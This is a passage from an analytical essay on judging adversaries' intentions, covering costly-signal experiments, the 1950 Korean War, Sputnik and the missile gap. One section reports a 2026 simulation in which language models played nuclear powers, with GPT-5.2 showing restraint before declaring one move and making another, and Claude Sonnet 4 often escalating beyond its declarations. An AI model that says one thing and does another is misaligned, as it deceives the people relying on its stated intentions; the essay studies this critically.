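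Leaders may differ from the public. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (2018), Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Jonathan Renshon presented a hypothetical crisis to members of the Israeli parliament. Sunk costs and tied hands both raised the members' estimates of a state's resolve, and had the same effect on the public. But the politicians differed among themselves in how credible they found the signals, and their general outlook on foreign policy explained these differences better than their military or political experience did.

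The two results are compatible because costly signals can work on average while working much less on the people the sender most needs to convince. The Israeli politicians also judged willingness to fight, whereas the Americans judged whether an adversary had become less hostile, and reassurance may be harder to convey than resolve. Neither experiment reproduces a surprise attack, in which a government has days to respond and its leader may feel humiliated by the adversary.

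### Restraint until it pays to strike

The errors described so far are the observer's own, but an adversary can also produce misleading evidence, most easily by behaving well for a time.

Suppose an aggressive state could attack now for a gain worth 40, or wait five years for a gain worth 100, with a 60% chance that the opportunity will still be there. Waiting has an expected value of 60, so the state waits, and in the meantime it looks like a status quo state. Now suppose restraint also requires it to destroy the missiles that the later attack would need. If that reduces the value of waiting to 30, the state will not make the concession, so a state that does make it gives evidence that it is not this kind of aggressor.

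Peaceful years are therefore informative only if an expansionist would have gained by attacking during them. Suppose a status quo state stays quiet in 99% of years, and an expansionist with a good opportunity in only 70%. Ten quiet years then multiply the odds in favour of "status quo" by about 32. If the expansionist is instead waiting for a better opportunity and stays quiet in 95% of years, the same ten years multiply the odds by only about 1.5. A government that treats the second record like the first will be badly surprised by an attack.

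Kenneth Payne of King's College London produced something like this in a simulation, described in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). The language models GPT-5.2 (OpenAI), Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) and Gemini 3 Flash (Google) played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair played six games and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, declared an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the declaration. Both sides moved at the same time. The options ran from surrender to full nuclear war, and Payne scored them on a scale up to 1,000, which he did not show the models.

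Nine games had no explicit deadline and twelve did. GPT-5.2 mostly held back when there was no deadline, and it lost all four of those games against the other models. It won six of its eight games with a deadline. In a game against Gemini, it spent 18 turns building what Payne describes as a pattern of restraint. On turn 18 it declared an escalation that Payne scores at 350 but took an action scored at only 80. On turn 19 it chose a campaign of nuclear strikes, scored at 725. Gemini had noted the gap between what GPT-5.2 declared and what it did, and had forecast a conventional offensive.

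Under the simulation's accident rule, any nuclear-level action had a 5% to 15% chance of being replaced with a more extreme one, and only the side that had chosen the action would know. The rule turned GPT-5.2's strikes into full nuclear war. An opponent that saw only the outcome would have thought GPT-5.2 had chosen a more extreme action than it did.

GPT-5.2 may not have planned this as a deception. Its declaration on the last turn matched its action, but Gemini could not see the declaration before making its own move. Payne leaves open whether the earlier restraint was deliberate preparation or whether the approaching deadline changed the model's behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4 was more regular. Its actions matched its declarations 84% of the time at low levels of conflict, but went further than it had announced 70% of the time at middle levels and 60% of the time at high levels. Its opponents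 did not adapt, although their record of earlier turns showed the pattern.

Payne acknowledges that twenty-one games is a small sample. He also built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story. The rules favoured escalation, because the side that took the stronger action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. This may help explain why no model chose any of the eight concession options. The models were trained on human writing that includes a great deal of Cold War strategy, so any resemblance between their reasoning and the theories is weak independent support for the theories.

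The simulation is better evidence about the observer's problem. Gemini's forecast would have been poor whether GPT-5.2 was deceiving it or only reacting to the deadline. In both cases, GPT-5.2 was likely to show restraint on the early turns, and those turns were weak evidence of what it would do on the last one.

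## North Korea's invasion of South Korea, June 1950

On 25 June 1950 the North Korean army crossed the 38th parallel, which had divided the Soviet and American occupation zones of Korea since 1945, and invaded the South. The Americans had to judge Soviet aims by what a Soviet ally did, whereas the British could judge German aims by Germany's own occupation of Prague. Within a week President Harry Truman had committed troops to a country his military planners had decided not to fight for. By the end of the year the United States was rearming on a scale he had declined to approve in the spring.

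### What Washington expected

The political scientist Alexander George, in *U.S. Reaction to North Korean Aggression*, reconstructed what American officials believed before and after the attack. He worked at first from reports in the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, and later checked them against the 1951 Senate testimony of the secretaries of state and defence and the Joint Chiefs of Staff. He found that officials had not thought an armed attack on South Korea was imminent, although they expected the Communists to act somewhere else in the coming months. They also thought that for several years the Soviet Union would avoid any open aggression that risked general war.

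American leaders based the second expectation largely on Soviet weakness. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb only in August 1949. Ellis (2026), in *The United States and the Causes of War*, writes that American leaders expected the Soviet Union to build a significant stockpile before risking a war that might escalate, and to keep North Korea under control in the meantime. One newspaper report placed the greatest danger in 1952 or later. The British Chiefs of Staff had reasoned the same way about Germany in the 1930s.

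Officials had little evidence for the first expectation. Early in 1950 the CIA reported that North Korea was capable of invading, but it had no reliable data on whether the North intended to, according to Station HYPO's *Start of Korean War the Lack of COMINT* (2025). The agencies that intercepted foreign communications had not monitored North Korea's steadily because the country was too low a priority. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, testified that officials had recognised the possibility of an attack but expected the North to keep using means short of war. Louis Johnson, the defence secretary, said intelligence had cried "wolf" too often for anyone to take new signs seriously. On 6 June the CIA passed on a report of a possible Kremlin conference about Southeast Asia.

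Paul Nitze, who ran the State Department's Policy Planning Staff, expected more trouble than some other officials did. In a study he circulated in February 1950, he wrote that the Soviets had become more willing to take risks, perhaps including the use of force in local areas. He listed Korea, Indochina, Berlin and Austria among the places where Moscow might test American resolve. *NSC-68*, a chapter of the Nitze biography *America's Cold Warrior*, also records his later complaint that the intelligence services had told policymakers the Soviets were likely to attack anywhere at any moment, but that such attacks might not take place. No event could contradict that estimate, so nobody could learn much by comparing it with what happened.

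### From Pyongyang to Moscow and beyond

In *Soviet Aims in Korea and the Origins of the Korean War, 1945-1950*, the historian Kathryn Weathersby (1993) concludes that Washington reacted less to the attack than to what it seemed to reveal about Soviet intentions. She points out that the American alarm seems odd at first, because the invading army was North Korean, not Soviet, and Korea had little strategic value for the United States. Both Korean governments were also determined to unify the country, and the United States had refused to give the South offensive weapons for fear that it would march north.

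Officials reached that conclusion by inferring first that Moscow had decided on the North Korean attack, and then that this decision was a sign of what Moscow planned for the rest of the world. The first inference fails if Kim Il Sung, the North Korean leader, acted on his own, and the second fails if Moscow backed the attack for reasons that applied only to Korea and its neighbours.

Doubt that Moscow ordered the attack also weakens the inference that it had a worldwide plan of armed expansion. Suppose, using invented figures, that an official gave a 25% chance that Moscow had such a plan. He thought Moscow had a 20% chance of ordering an attack on South Korea that year if it had the plan, and a 5% chance if it had only regional aims. If North Korea could attack only on Soviet orders, the likelihood ratio is 4, and the attack raises the probability of a worldwide plan from 25% to 57%. Now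 add a further 5% chance that Kim would attack without orders, whatever Moscow wanted. The attack then had a 25% chance if Moscow had a worldwide plan and a 10% chance if it had only regional aims. The likelihood ratio falls to 2.5, and the probability of a worldwide plan rises only to 45%.

The Truman administration took for granted that Moscow was behind the attack. On 26 June the CIA (1950) wrote that the Kremlin had sponsored it, had probably expected no firm Western response and was not willing to start a global war. It added that success in Korea would encourage similar ventures elsewhere in the Far East. George explains that Truman and Acheson avoided accusing Moscow in public because they wanted to let the Soviet leaders call off the invasion without losing face.

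Later historians were less sure. Bruce Cumings argued in 1990 that Soviet control over North Korea was flimsy and that Kim could have acted independently. He also left open the possibility that the South had provoked the fighting.

### Kim's requests and Stalin's consent

Soviet records that became available in the 1990s answer most of the first question. *Should We Fear This?* (Weathersby, 2002) uses them to trace Kim's requests from the beginning. In March 1949, Kim told Joseph Stalin in Moscow that the time had come to unify Korea by force. Stalin refused, saying that the northern army was not clearly superior to the southern one, that American troops were still in the South and would interfere, and that the Soviet Union had an agreement with the United States about the 38th parallel. But he did not object in principle, and he told Kim that if the South attacked first, the North could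 counterattack and everyone would understand.

That spring Stalin himself misjudged a great power by the behaviour of its ally. South Korean forces were raiding across the border, and he assumed that the raids reflected American intentions. When he heard that American troops were about to leave, he concluded that the Americans wanted to free the South to invade. In fact the Americans and the South Koreans both feared that the southern state would collapse once the troops had gone. In August the general in charge of the American advisers said he had told the South Koreans that if they invaded the North, the advisers would pull out and economic aid would stop. The Soviet ambassador in Pyongyang had enough spies in Seoul to find this out, but he repeated Stalin's opinion back to him with supporting detail.

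The American troops left in June 1949, and no invasion of the North followed. Kim then proposed a limited attack to seize the Ongjin peninsula and some nearby territory. Stalin turned the idea down in September because he thought it would start a full war for which the North was not ready. In a draft of the decision, two senior Soviet officials predicted that the United States would take the matter to the United Nations and get its consent to send troops, which is roughly what happened in June 1950.

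In January 1950 Stalin told Kim that he was ready to help, and in April they discussed the attack in Moscow. According to a Soviet summary of the talks, Stalin's reasons were that the Communists had won the civil war in China, so China had troops to spare, and that the Americans had not fought to prevent that victory. He also noted that the Soviet Union now had an alliance with China and an atomic bomb, and that information from the United States suggested "the prevailing mood is not to interfere". Even so, he wanted to consider once more whether the Americans would intervene. He approved the attack only on condition that Mao Zedong, the Chinese leader, agreed, and he told Kim not to count on Soviet troops, especially if American troops arrived.

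North Korea planned to win before anyone could respond. It would offer peaceful unification, expecting the South to reject it, and then open the fighting at Ongjin to obscure who had started it. Kim promised that the war would take three days and that a large uprising in the South would help. When Kim visited Beijing in May, Mao warned him that the Americans might intervene. Mao still agreed, but he was in no position to refuse because he had just concluded an alliance with the Soviet Union that China needed.

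Weathersby infers from the timing that the information from the United States was probably a secret policy paper of December 1949, which left the Asian mainland outside the American defence line. Stalin could have obtained it through Donald Maclean, a British official who spied for him. Acheson described the same line in a public speech on 12 January 1950, and his critics later accused him of giving North Korea a green light. Matray (2002), in *Dean Acheson's Press Club Speech Reexamined*, finds little sign in the Soviet documents that the speech mattered, though other historians cite a former Soviet official who said it had influenced Stalin.

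Whatever his source, Stalin was right about American policy, but his forecast depended on that policy and the attack changed it. In the American RadioWorks interview *Stalin's Go-ahead*, Weathersby agrees that Stalin read the information correctly but did not expect the Americans to change their minds.

Stalin was never confident that the United States would stay out. In American RadioWorks' *Stalin's Fear of America*, Weathersby traces his fear of war with the United States to the German invasion of 1941, when he came close to losing everything. American support for South Korea grew during the spring of 1950, and in March Congress approved a $100 million aid package. Stalin became more worried as the date of the attack approached, but he let it go ahead. Jervis's later remark that Stalin felt sure the United States would not resist is therefore too strong.

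Washington was right that Moscow backed the invasion, but Kim initiated it. Stueck (1998), in *The Korean War As History*, quotes Weathersby's judgement that North Korea could not take any significant action without Soviet approval. He also cites a North Korean exile's testimony that Soviet officers drew up the plan of attack.

Soviet consent to Kim's request is weaker evidence of worldwide aims than a Soviet order to attack would be. Suppose a Soviet government with a worldwide plan had a 90% chance of granting the request, and one with regional aims had a 60% chance because the gain looked easy. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, so the official who initially gave a worldwide plan a 25% chance should raise that estimate only to 33%.

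The summary of the April talks is limited evidence of Stalin's motives. It records what he told an ally he wanted both to encourage and to restrain, and he may have kept other reasons to himself. Stueck, who wrote before Weathersby published the summary, thought the new documents had not helped historians understand Stalin's motives much better.

### Five readings of the attack

American officials had none of this evidence in the summer of 1950. George found five explanations circulating among them, each with different implications for what Moscow would do next.

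| Reading | Did Moscow plan more attacks? | If the US resisted in Korea | If the US did not resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion | Yes, on a fixed plan | The main blow would still fall elsewhere | The main blow would still fall elsewhere |
| Probe of a weak point | Only where it found weakness | Moscow would pull back | Moscow would take the gain and stay cautious |
| Test of will | Yes, depending on the result | Moscow would pull back and hold off elsewhere | Moscow would attack more boldly |
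| Demonstration of strength | Yes, in some versions | The demonstration would fail | America's allies would lose heart |
| Move in Far Eastern policy | Not as part of a worldwide plan | Moscow would hold on unless the pressure was heavy | Moscow would be stronger against Japan |

When Truman's advisers met on 25 June, General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, suggested that the invasion might be a diversion. One newspaper reported that he asked whether a major Soviet attack would follow, possibly on Iran. A month later, the *New York Times* reported that some senior officials still believed Moscow was planning a big war. George thinks the idea of a diversion appealed to officials because they had been expecting Communist moves elsewhere. Although they had failed to predict the invasion, they could keep their earlier forecast by treating it as the opening move.

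American officials looked for evidence of a wider war and found little. On 27 June the United States asked Moscow to use its influence to get the North Koreans to withdraw. Two days later the Soviet government declined, blamed the South and said it followed a principle of non-interference. Officials found the reply reassuring, and the next day Truman committed ground troops, though George cannot show that the reply influenced the decision. The reply was weak evidence that Moscow did not plan a wider war, because a government preparing one would also have wanted to sound uninvolved.

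A better sign came on 28 June, when the CIA reported no Soviet military preparations in Germany and Austria. But in February the Joint Chiefs had informally judged that the Soviet Union could launch a major attack without the usual signs of mobilisation. Anyone who believed that could learn little from the CIA's report. The CIA's *ORE 58-50* (1950), a later set of estimates that the president had requested, still allowed that the Soviet Union might decide to resort to global war.

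No second attack followed, which counts heavily against the theory that the invasion was a diversion, because that theory predicted a second attack whatever the United States did in Korea. Stueck proposes a milder version, in which Stalin accepted the risk of American intervention partly because intervention would draw American resources away from Europe. The purpose would then have been to relieve pressure on the Soviet Union in Europe, not to prepare an attack there.

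The idea of a probe probably came from George Kennan, Nitze's predecessor, who had argued in 1947 that Soviet leaders advance where they find weakness and retreat when they meet strength. In the first days after the attack, one reporter described this view as the consensus at the State Department. By late July some officials with experience of the Russians conceded that Moscow had adopted a much riskier policy, but they still thought it had been trying for a quick and easy victory. The Soviet records support that second judgment.

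Their theory did less well at predicting a retreat. After Truman announced air and naval support for the South on 27 June, officials hoped that the Kremlin would call off the invasion, but the North Koreans kept advancing. George says the simplest explanation is that the United States had not yet applied enough pressure. He adds that Kennan's theory is hard to refute because it did not specify how much pressure would be enough. In October, when the North Korean army was near collapse, Stalin looked to China to rescue it rather than accept defeat.

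Truman, and perhaps Acheson, leaned towards the third reading, that Moscow was testing whether the West would resist open aggression. One man at Truman's meetings compared the attack to Hitler's reoccupation of the Rhineland. They feared that Stalin, like Hitler, would grow bolder if nobody resisted. Kennan's theory predicted the opposite, that Soviet leaders would avoid risky adventures after an easy success. The columnist Walter Lippmann warned against treating Stalin as another Hitler, because Stalin expanded through satellites without committing his own army.

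The absence of further attacks cannot settle this dispute, because both theories predicted restraint if the United States resisted, as it did. The Soviet summary does count against the view that Stalin meant the invasion as a test. A government sets a test to find out the answer, but Stalin thought he already knew it and planned a war too short for the Americans to join.

The officials who feared the invasion was a test may still have been right about the consequences of doing nothing. Stalin had reasoned that the United States would not fight for Korea because it had not fought for China. Weathersby thinks that if the United States had let South Korea fall, Stalin would have drawn the same conclusion about Taiwan and perhaps northern Iran.

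The columnists Joseph and Stewart Alsop reported the fourth view, that Moscow wanted to display its strength and the weakness of the West. On 8 July the CIA's *Consequences of the Korean Incident* (1950) combined this with the testing view, judging that the Soviets probably aimed to test American commitments and undermine other countries' confidence in American support. It also correctly judged that Moscow had expected the United States to stay out and South Korea to collapse quickly. Within days of the invasion, the East German press was encouraging readers to conclude that America had deserted Korea and that Germans should look to Moscow for protection.

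But Stalin had approved a plan to disguise who started the war, which would have been a poor way to demonstrate Soviet strength. It was still reasonable to worry that America's allies might lose confidence in it if it let South Korea fall, whether or not Stalin intended that.

John Foster Dulles, who was preparing a peace treaty with Japan for the State Department, gave the main version of the fifth reading in a speech. He thought Moscow wanted to stop the United States from bringing Japan into the Western camp, and to place Japan between Soviet-held Sakhalin to the north and a Communist Korea to the west. In the same speech he endorsed the idea that the invasion was a test, so officials did not always treat the readings as competing explanations. Unlike the others, the fifth reading allowed for defensive motives. It also implied that Korea mattered too much to Moscow for a quick retreat.

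The Soviet records support Dulles on Japan, though not on every detail. In a June 1945 paper, the Soviet Foreign Ministry wrote that Japan must be "forever excluded from Korea". Weathersby finds that Stalin's main concern about the peninsula was always a future Japanese attack through it, and that he was content with a divided Korea until April 1950. His change of mind was part of a bolder policy across East Asia. He also signed a new treaty with China, recognised the Communist government in Vietnam and told the Japanese Communists to become more aggressive. However, the summary of the April talks does not mention the Japanese peace treaty. Matray thinks Stalin acted more from weakness than from strength, because he was certain that South Korea would eventually attack and feared that the North would not survive.

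None of the five readings gave any weight to what Kim wanted. According to Stueck, Kim passionately wanted to unite Korea under his own rule, and his army had the advantage for the moment. Officials who divided all the probability among Soviet motives were bound to overestimate the likelihood of some of them.

### NSC-68 and rearmament

In January 1950, Truman asked for a review of American objectives in light of Soviet nuclear weapons. A team under Nitze wrote a seventy-page report, NSC-68. NSC-68 assumed that the Kremlin sought to impose its authority on the rest of the world, and warned that Soviet aggression was more likely to be piecemeal than total. Nitze thought the necessary effort would cost about $50 billion a year, but he left the figure out because other officials would never have agreed to it. Johnson, who had promised Truman to keep defence costs down, stormed out of a meeting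 about the draft on 22 March. Truman received the report on 7 April but did not adopt it.

After the invasion Truman asked Congress for another $10 billion for defence. Johnson approved an increase in the army from 630,000 to 834,000, and the plans added 44 combat ships to the navy's 238 and ten wings to the air force's 48. On 30 September Truman approved NSC-68, which tripled the defence budget for the next fiscal year. In December, after China had entered the war, he requested a further $16.8 billion to fund forces roughly twice the size of June's.

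Much of the build-up was for Europe. Truman asked for $4 billion in additional military aid, most of it for NATO members. On 9 September he promised to strengthen American forces in Europe, and in 1951 he sent four more divisions there. The United States also moved to rearm West Germany, defend Taiwan and support the French in Indochina. It made a separate peace with Japan and kept forces in Okinawa and South Korea. Stalin had approved a war near Japan partly to protect the Soviet Union from that direction, but the war strengthened the American position there.

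Jervis (1980), in *The Impact of the Korean War on the Cold War*, argues that the war brought about most of the features that people associate with the Cold War, including high American defence budgets, military commitments around the world and the militarisation of NATO. He thinks American policy would have been very different without Korea, and that no other event in sight could have had the same effect. He argues against theories that trace the Cold War to the needs of the American political and economic system, or to the expected rivalry between two dominant powers. Both conditions existed before June 1950, but these features appeared only afterwards.

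One objection is that NSC-68 had taken the same view of Soviet aims in April, so the invasion gave officials an occasion for a policy they already wanted. Some historians go further. Cumings suggests that Acheson left South Korea out of his defence line to encourage an attack that would justify rearmament. Stueck replies that nobody can disprove this, but that Acheson had more ordinary reasons: a promise to defend South Korea but not Taiwan would have been politically risky, and the military thought Korea was a bad place to fight.

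The April report shows what Nitze and his colleagues believed, but it does not show that the government would have paid for their policy. When the war began, officials had not agreed what the policy would cost, the defence secretary opposed it, the president had not approved it, and Nitze was hoping for a public campaign to win support for it. This supports Jervis's argument. His claim that no substitute for the war was in sight is harder to establish, because the Soviet bomb and the Communist victory in China had both come in the second half of 1949, and another shock might have had some of the same effect. Spending might well have risen without the war, but it is hard to see how it would have tripled in a year.

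Not all of the increase in American military spending reflected a change in beliefs about Moscow. Some of the money paid for the fighting in Korea. The war had also weakened political opposition to a build-up, so officials could now get the one they had wanted in April, even if they had learned nothing new about Stalin.

### Which conclusions were justified

Officials were right to change their view of what Moscow would allow an ally to do. They had thought open aggression unlikely for several years, and it had now happened with Soviet weapons and planning. Stalin had refused Kim while the risk looked high and agreed when it looked lower. He behaved like what Yarhi-Milo calls an opportunistic state, which should respond to deterrence. Weathersby told American RadioWorks that Stalin would never have approved the invasion if the United States had made clear that it would defend South Korea.

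American officials also had good reason to change their view of their own planning. The planners had decided that Korea had no strategic value and ruled out using American forces there. George finds no sign that they considered whether the United States might want to fight for another reason, such as its reputation or the authority of the United Nations. When Truman's advisers met on 25 June, the Joint Chiefs had no recommendations to make.

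Officials concluded that Moscow had become more willing to risk a world war, and they were partly right. The Alsops wrote that the Kremlin had "clearly and consciously" risked one. Stalin approved an attack that he knew might bring in the Americans, so officials had previously overestimated his caution. But he had waited until he thought American intervention was unlikely, and he had told Kim that any reinforcements would have to come from China. Stalin had misjudged how the United States would respond, and officials mistook that misjudgment for a greater willingness to take risks.

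The belief that Moscow planned a wider offensive, with West Germany or Iran as the next target, had the weakest support. It depended on inferring worldwide plans from a decision about Korea, and nothing in Weathersby's documents confirms it. The mistake could be recognized at the time, since the CIA had judged on the second day of the war that Moscow did not want a global conflict.

Some precautions were still reasonable, because American conventional forces were weak and a Soviet attack in Europe would have been disastrous. Others looked threatening to the countries they were meant to deter. On 27 June, Truman sent the Seventh Fleet to protect Taiwan, partly to discourage further Communist attacks. George suggests that Soviet leaders may have concluded that the United States had invited the invasion to justify a more aggressive policy in Asia, and so become less willing to retreat. He had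 no Soviet documents to test this.

The effect on China is clearer. Ellis writes that the fleet strengthened Mao's suspicion that Washington was preparing an offensive against him, and that the American advance towards the Chinese border that autumn convinced him his regime was in danger. In November China launched a major offensive and drove the American-led forces back across the 38th parallel.

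## The launch of Sputnik, October 1957

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, an aluminium ball of about 180 pounds that sent out a radio beep. Americans had learned from the invasion of South Korea what Moscow would let an ally do. The launch of Sputnik was not an attack, so they could learn about Soviet aims from it only indirectly, through what it revealed about Soviet rockets. Sputnik alarmed the public so much that people still call a rival's unexpected technical success a "Sputnik moment", as they did with the AI systems AlphaGo in 2016–17 and DeepSeek in 2025.

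### What the satellite proved

Washington's main worry was the intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead from Soviet territory to the United States. In December 1957 a joint estimate by the American intelligence agencies, CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), used the satellites' weights to calculate how far Soviet rockets could carry a warhead. To put the first Sputnik's 185 pounds into orbit, a rocket needed a first stage with about 100 tons of thrust and a second with about 35. The same two stages could carry a 2,000-pound warhead 3,800 to 4,500 nautical miles. The second Sputnik, launched on 3 November, weighed 1,120 pounds. If a two-stage rocket had lifted it, that rocket could have carried the warhead 5,000 to 6,000 miles, about the range needed to reach every important American target. The weights came from Soviet announcements, but the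 agencies already believed that the Soviet Union had a 100-ton motor.

The launches were therefore strong evidence of thrust, but they added little evidence about accuracy. The agencies thought Soviet planners wanted half their missiles to land within five nautical miles of the target, but a satellite can reach orbit with guidance errors that would make a missile miss by much more. The Soviet Union's 700-mile missile was better evidence of accuracy, because its guidance was already more precise than a satellite launch required.

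Sputnik did not show that a warhead could survive the heat of re-entry, since the satellite did not have to come down in one piece. Moscow claimed to have solved that problem in a missile test in August, but no American had watched it. One Pentagon intelligence chief thought the August firing had been a rehearsal for the satellite launch rather than a missile test.

The danger depended largely on how many missiles the Soviet Union would deploy, and the launches gave no information about that either. The agencies expected about half of the missiles to work. At that rate, ten missiles would deliver about five warheads, and 500 would deliver about 250.

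### What American intelligence had forecast

The launch surprised the public much more than it surprised the government. *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley, 2016) traces the forecasts. US intelligence agencies estimated in December 1955 that the Soviet Union could orbit a simple satellite by 1958, and in March 1957 that it could do so that year. In July a Soviet scientist told a colleague that the launch would come in September or October. The CIA published the article in its own journal and had an interest in clearing itself of failure, but the dated documents quoted in the article support the claim.

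On 10 October Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, told the president and his senior advisers that the launch had not come as a surprise, according to the minutes of the National Security Council (1957). A CIA review the next year, however, noted that the agency had said the Soviet Union could launch a satellite in 1957 but had never predicted that it would.

Most Americans had seen none of these forecasts. Ryan and Keeley find that the CIA had briefed only a few senior members of Congress on the Soviet satellite. The country was therefore shocked largely because of official secrecy and because people had paid little attention to public Soviet announcements. The strength of that reaction did not indicate how much the launch revealed.

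Donald Quarles, the deputy defence secretary, told the council that Soviet long-range rocketry was even more advanced than the government had thought. The intelligence agencies also made a large change to their estimate of Soviet capability. CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles* records that they brought forward the expected date of the first Soviet ICBM force from 1960–61 to some time between mid-1958 and mid-1959.

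### Eisenhower

Five days after the launch, reporters asked President Dwight Eisenhower whether he was more worried about the country's security. Eisenhower (1957), in *The President's News Conference*, replied that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions, "not one iota", except that it proved the Soviet Union had a very powerful rocket. He said he knew nothing about the rocket's accuracy, and that nobody could tell how useful it would be in war without knowing that. The intelligence estimate two months later contained much the same view.

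Eisenhower had been thinking about Soviet missiles for years, and his staff secretary recalled that the launch mattered to him mainly for what it showed about those missiles. He modestly revised his estimate of Soviet capability but did not visibly revise his estimate of Soviet intentions. At the council meeting on 10 October, Dulles said that Moscow was using the launch to impress the Middle East and poorer countries. Nobody in the minutes suggested that it made a Soviet attack more likely. The United States was preparing its own satellite for the same international scientific year, so treating a satellite as a sign of aggression would have been odd.

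Eisenhower was less perceptive about how the public would react. In 1955 his adviser Nelson Rockefeller had warned him that the prestige at stake made launching a satellite "a race that we cannot afford to lose". Eisenhower had nevertheless chosen a slower programme, partly to avoid delaying military missiles. In November 1957 Dulles advised him to reveal that American aircraft could photograph Soviet missile sites, but he declined, so he could not show the public why he was calm. By then he was making concessions on the satellite programme. Time's *Turnabout* reports that the administration added an Army rocket to it.

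### The Gaither committee

On 7 November Eisenhower received a secret report from the Security Resources Panel (1957), a group of outside experts usually called the Gaither committee after its first chairman, H. Rowan Gaither. The panel had begun studying how to protect civilians from nuclear attack in May. It warned that by 1959 Soviet missiles might be able to destroy almost all of the Strategic Air Command, the American nuclear bomber force, on the ground. It wrote that the risk would be "unacceptable" if the government did not act at once.

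The panel wanted to spend $19 billion over five years on making the nuclear forces safer and larger, and another $25 billion on protecting civilians. The whole defence budget was then $38 billion a year. Among other things, it proposed raising the first American force of ICBMs from 80 to 600.

Very little of this alarm came from new information about the Soviet Union. CIA's *Review of the Gaither Report* found that, with a few exceptions, the agency had given a Senate subcommittee that month all the significant statements about Soviet capabilities that the report contained. The panel had looked closely at American weaknesses. Robert Sprague, who had taken over as its director, told Eisenhower privately how few bombers could have taken off on a recent day within the likely warning time. Findings like this can also raise a threat estimate, because an adversary's ability to destroy a force depends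 partly on how well the force is protected.

The panel did not revise its view of Soviet intentions, because it had settled that view from the start. It had found nothing in Soviet policy since 1945 "to refute the conclusion that USSR intentions are expansionist". That is a weak test, because a frightened Soviet government might have followed much the same policy. The panel added that Soviet military power went beyond the needs of defence. Glaser recommends this kind of inference, but the panel did not try to estimate how much military power a government that feared American bombers would have wanted.

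When the council discussed the report, John Foster Dulles, by then secretary of state, questioned the link between Soviet strength and Soviet expansion (Office of the Historian, *Memorandum of Discussion at the 343d Meeting of the National Security Council*, 1957). He said the Soviet Union had made its greatest gains between 1945 and 1950, when the United States was at its most powerful, and no appreciable gains since, although the Soviets now had a large nuclear force. He did not explain why, and deterrence may be part of the reason. But his argument shows that the panel could not predict Soviet conduct from a growing arsenal alone.

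Eisenhower wanted to avoid both panic and complacency. He remarked that a group in the Kremlin would probably adopt the whole programme regardless of its effect on the people, but that his government could not. In January 1958 the council asked for further reports on air defence, the nuclear forces and fallout shelters.

### Congress and the press

Senator Stuart Symington, a former secretary of the Air Force, said the United States had to act immediately to catch up. He called for a special session of Congress, a single official in charge of missiles and an end to the ceiling on defence spending. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Ike, Scientists Plan Discussions On Missiles, Satellite Progress* (1957), he thought the Soviet Union had no operational ICBM but would have one within two or three years. His forecast was not extreme, since the secret estimate two months later gave an earlier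 date.

Sputnik could hardly have darkened Symington's view of Soviet intentions. In a January 1951 memorandum, quoted in Ojserkis's *The United States & the Beginning of the Cold War Arms Race*, he had asked Truman, "Who doubts any longer that the Soviets will attack when ready?" Anybody who is nearly certain that an adversary will attack once it can bases his estimate of the threat on capability alone.

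Other critics mostly attacked their own government. Lyndon Johnson, then a Democratic senator, mocked the claim that the American satellite would be better, suggesting it might have chrome trim and automatic windscreen wipers. Representative William Minshall said the CIA had been "asleep at the switch". Journalists wrote of an intelligence failure. These critics changed their minds about American competence and about how soon Soviet missiles might arrive, but the quotations Ryan and Keeley collect contain no new argument about what Moscow wanted.

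### The missile gap

Over the next three years, politicians compared the number of missiles the United States planned to build with the number American intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have. The difference became known as the missile gap. The projections of Soviet missiles came from a series of National Intelligence Estimates, the agencies' joint judgements.

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM force |
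|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 10 missiles between mid-1958 and mid-1959, 100 a year later, 500 after two or at most three years |
| August 1958 | 100 missiles in 1960, 500 in 1961 or at the latest 1962 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 launchers in mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 launchers in service at that time |

The August 1958 figures are quoted from the online article *Missile gap*. The others are in the December 1957 estimate and in CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), a set of papers that CIA official Howard Stoertz had prepared in 1968. Even the last figure was too high. A later estimate, which the Office of the Historian published, put the entire deployment of the first Soviet ICBM at four launchers in one complex, while the forecast for mid-1961 had been at least 35 times that number.

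In December 1957 the agencies judged that the Soviet Union could produce the missiles, build the sites and train the crews at the rate in their figures, and they assumed that it would want to. The February 1960 estimate was the first to forecast what it probably would do. By then the agencies were counting launchers, because a missile is of little use without one. CIA (1975) dates the agencies' quarrel over the size of the programme to the estimates of late 1959. The Air Force often argued for higher numbers and the Army for lower ones, but in early 1960 all the agencies thought that more than 200 missiles on launchers by mid-1961 was unlikely.

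No agency had seen the Soviet missile force whose size it was estimating. In a 1960 estimate, reproduced in the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate*, the agencies acknowledged that an exhaustive review had not positively identified any launch site outside the test range. They inferred that the missiles were being mass-produced from the success of the tests, their growing frequency and the time that had passed since they began. The shortage of new Soviet bombers also seemed to fit this inference, because the agencies presumed that Moscow had cut back on bombers to pay for missiles.

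Stoertz writes that the estimators refused to treat the lack of evidence of deployment as evidence that there was none. They were right that it proved nothing, but they should have given it some weight. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the Soviet Union had either a large force at 20 sites or a small one at a single site, and that American cameras had covered a random 5% of the places where a site might be. The chance of missing all 20 sites would be 0.95^20, or about 36%, while the chance of missing the single site would be 95%. Finding nothing should then multiply the odds in favour of the small force by about 2.7. With 20% coverage, it should multiply them by about 69. Camouflage or bad weather would lower these multipliers, but finding nothing quite quickly becomes strong evidence as the search widens.

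American satellites began photographing the Soviet Union in August 1960 under the Corona programme, according to the National Security Archive. In mid-1961 the agencies found that Soviet missile deployment was nothing like their estimates. They concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in 1958 to deploy only a few first-generation missiles and wait for a better design. The first missile was powerful and reliable, as the tests had shown, but too cumbersome to deploy in quantity. A large rocket is useful for launching heavy satellites, so success in space was a poor guide to how many missiles the Soviet Union would deploy.

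### Khrushchev's boasts

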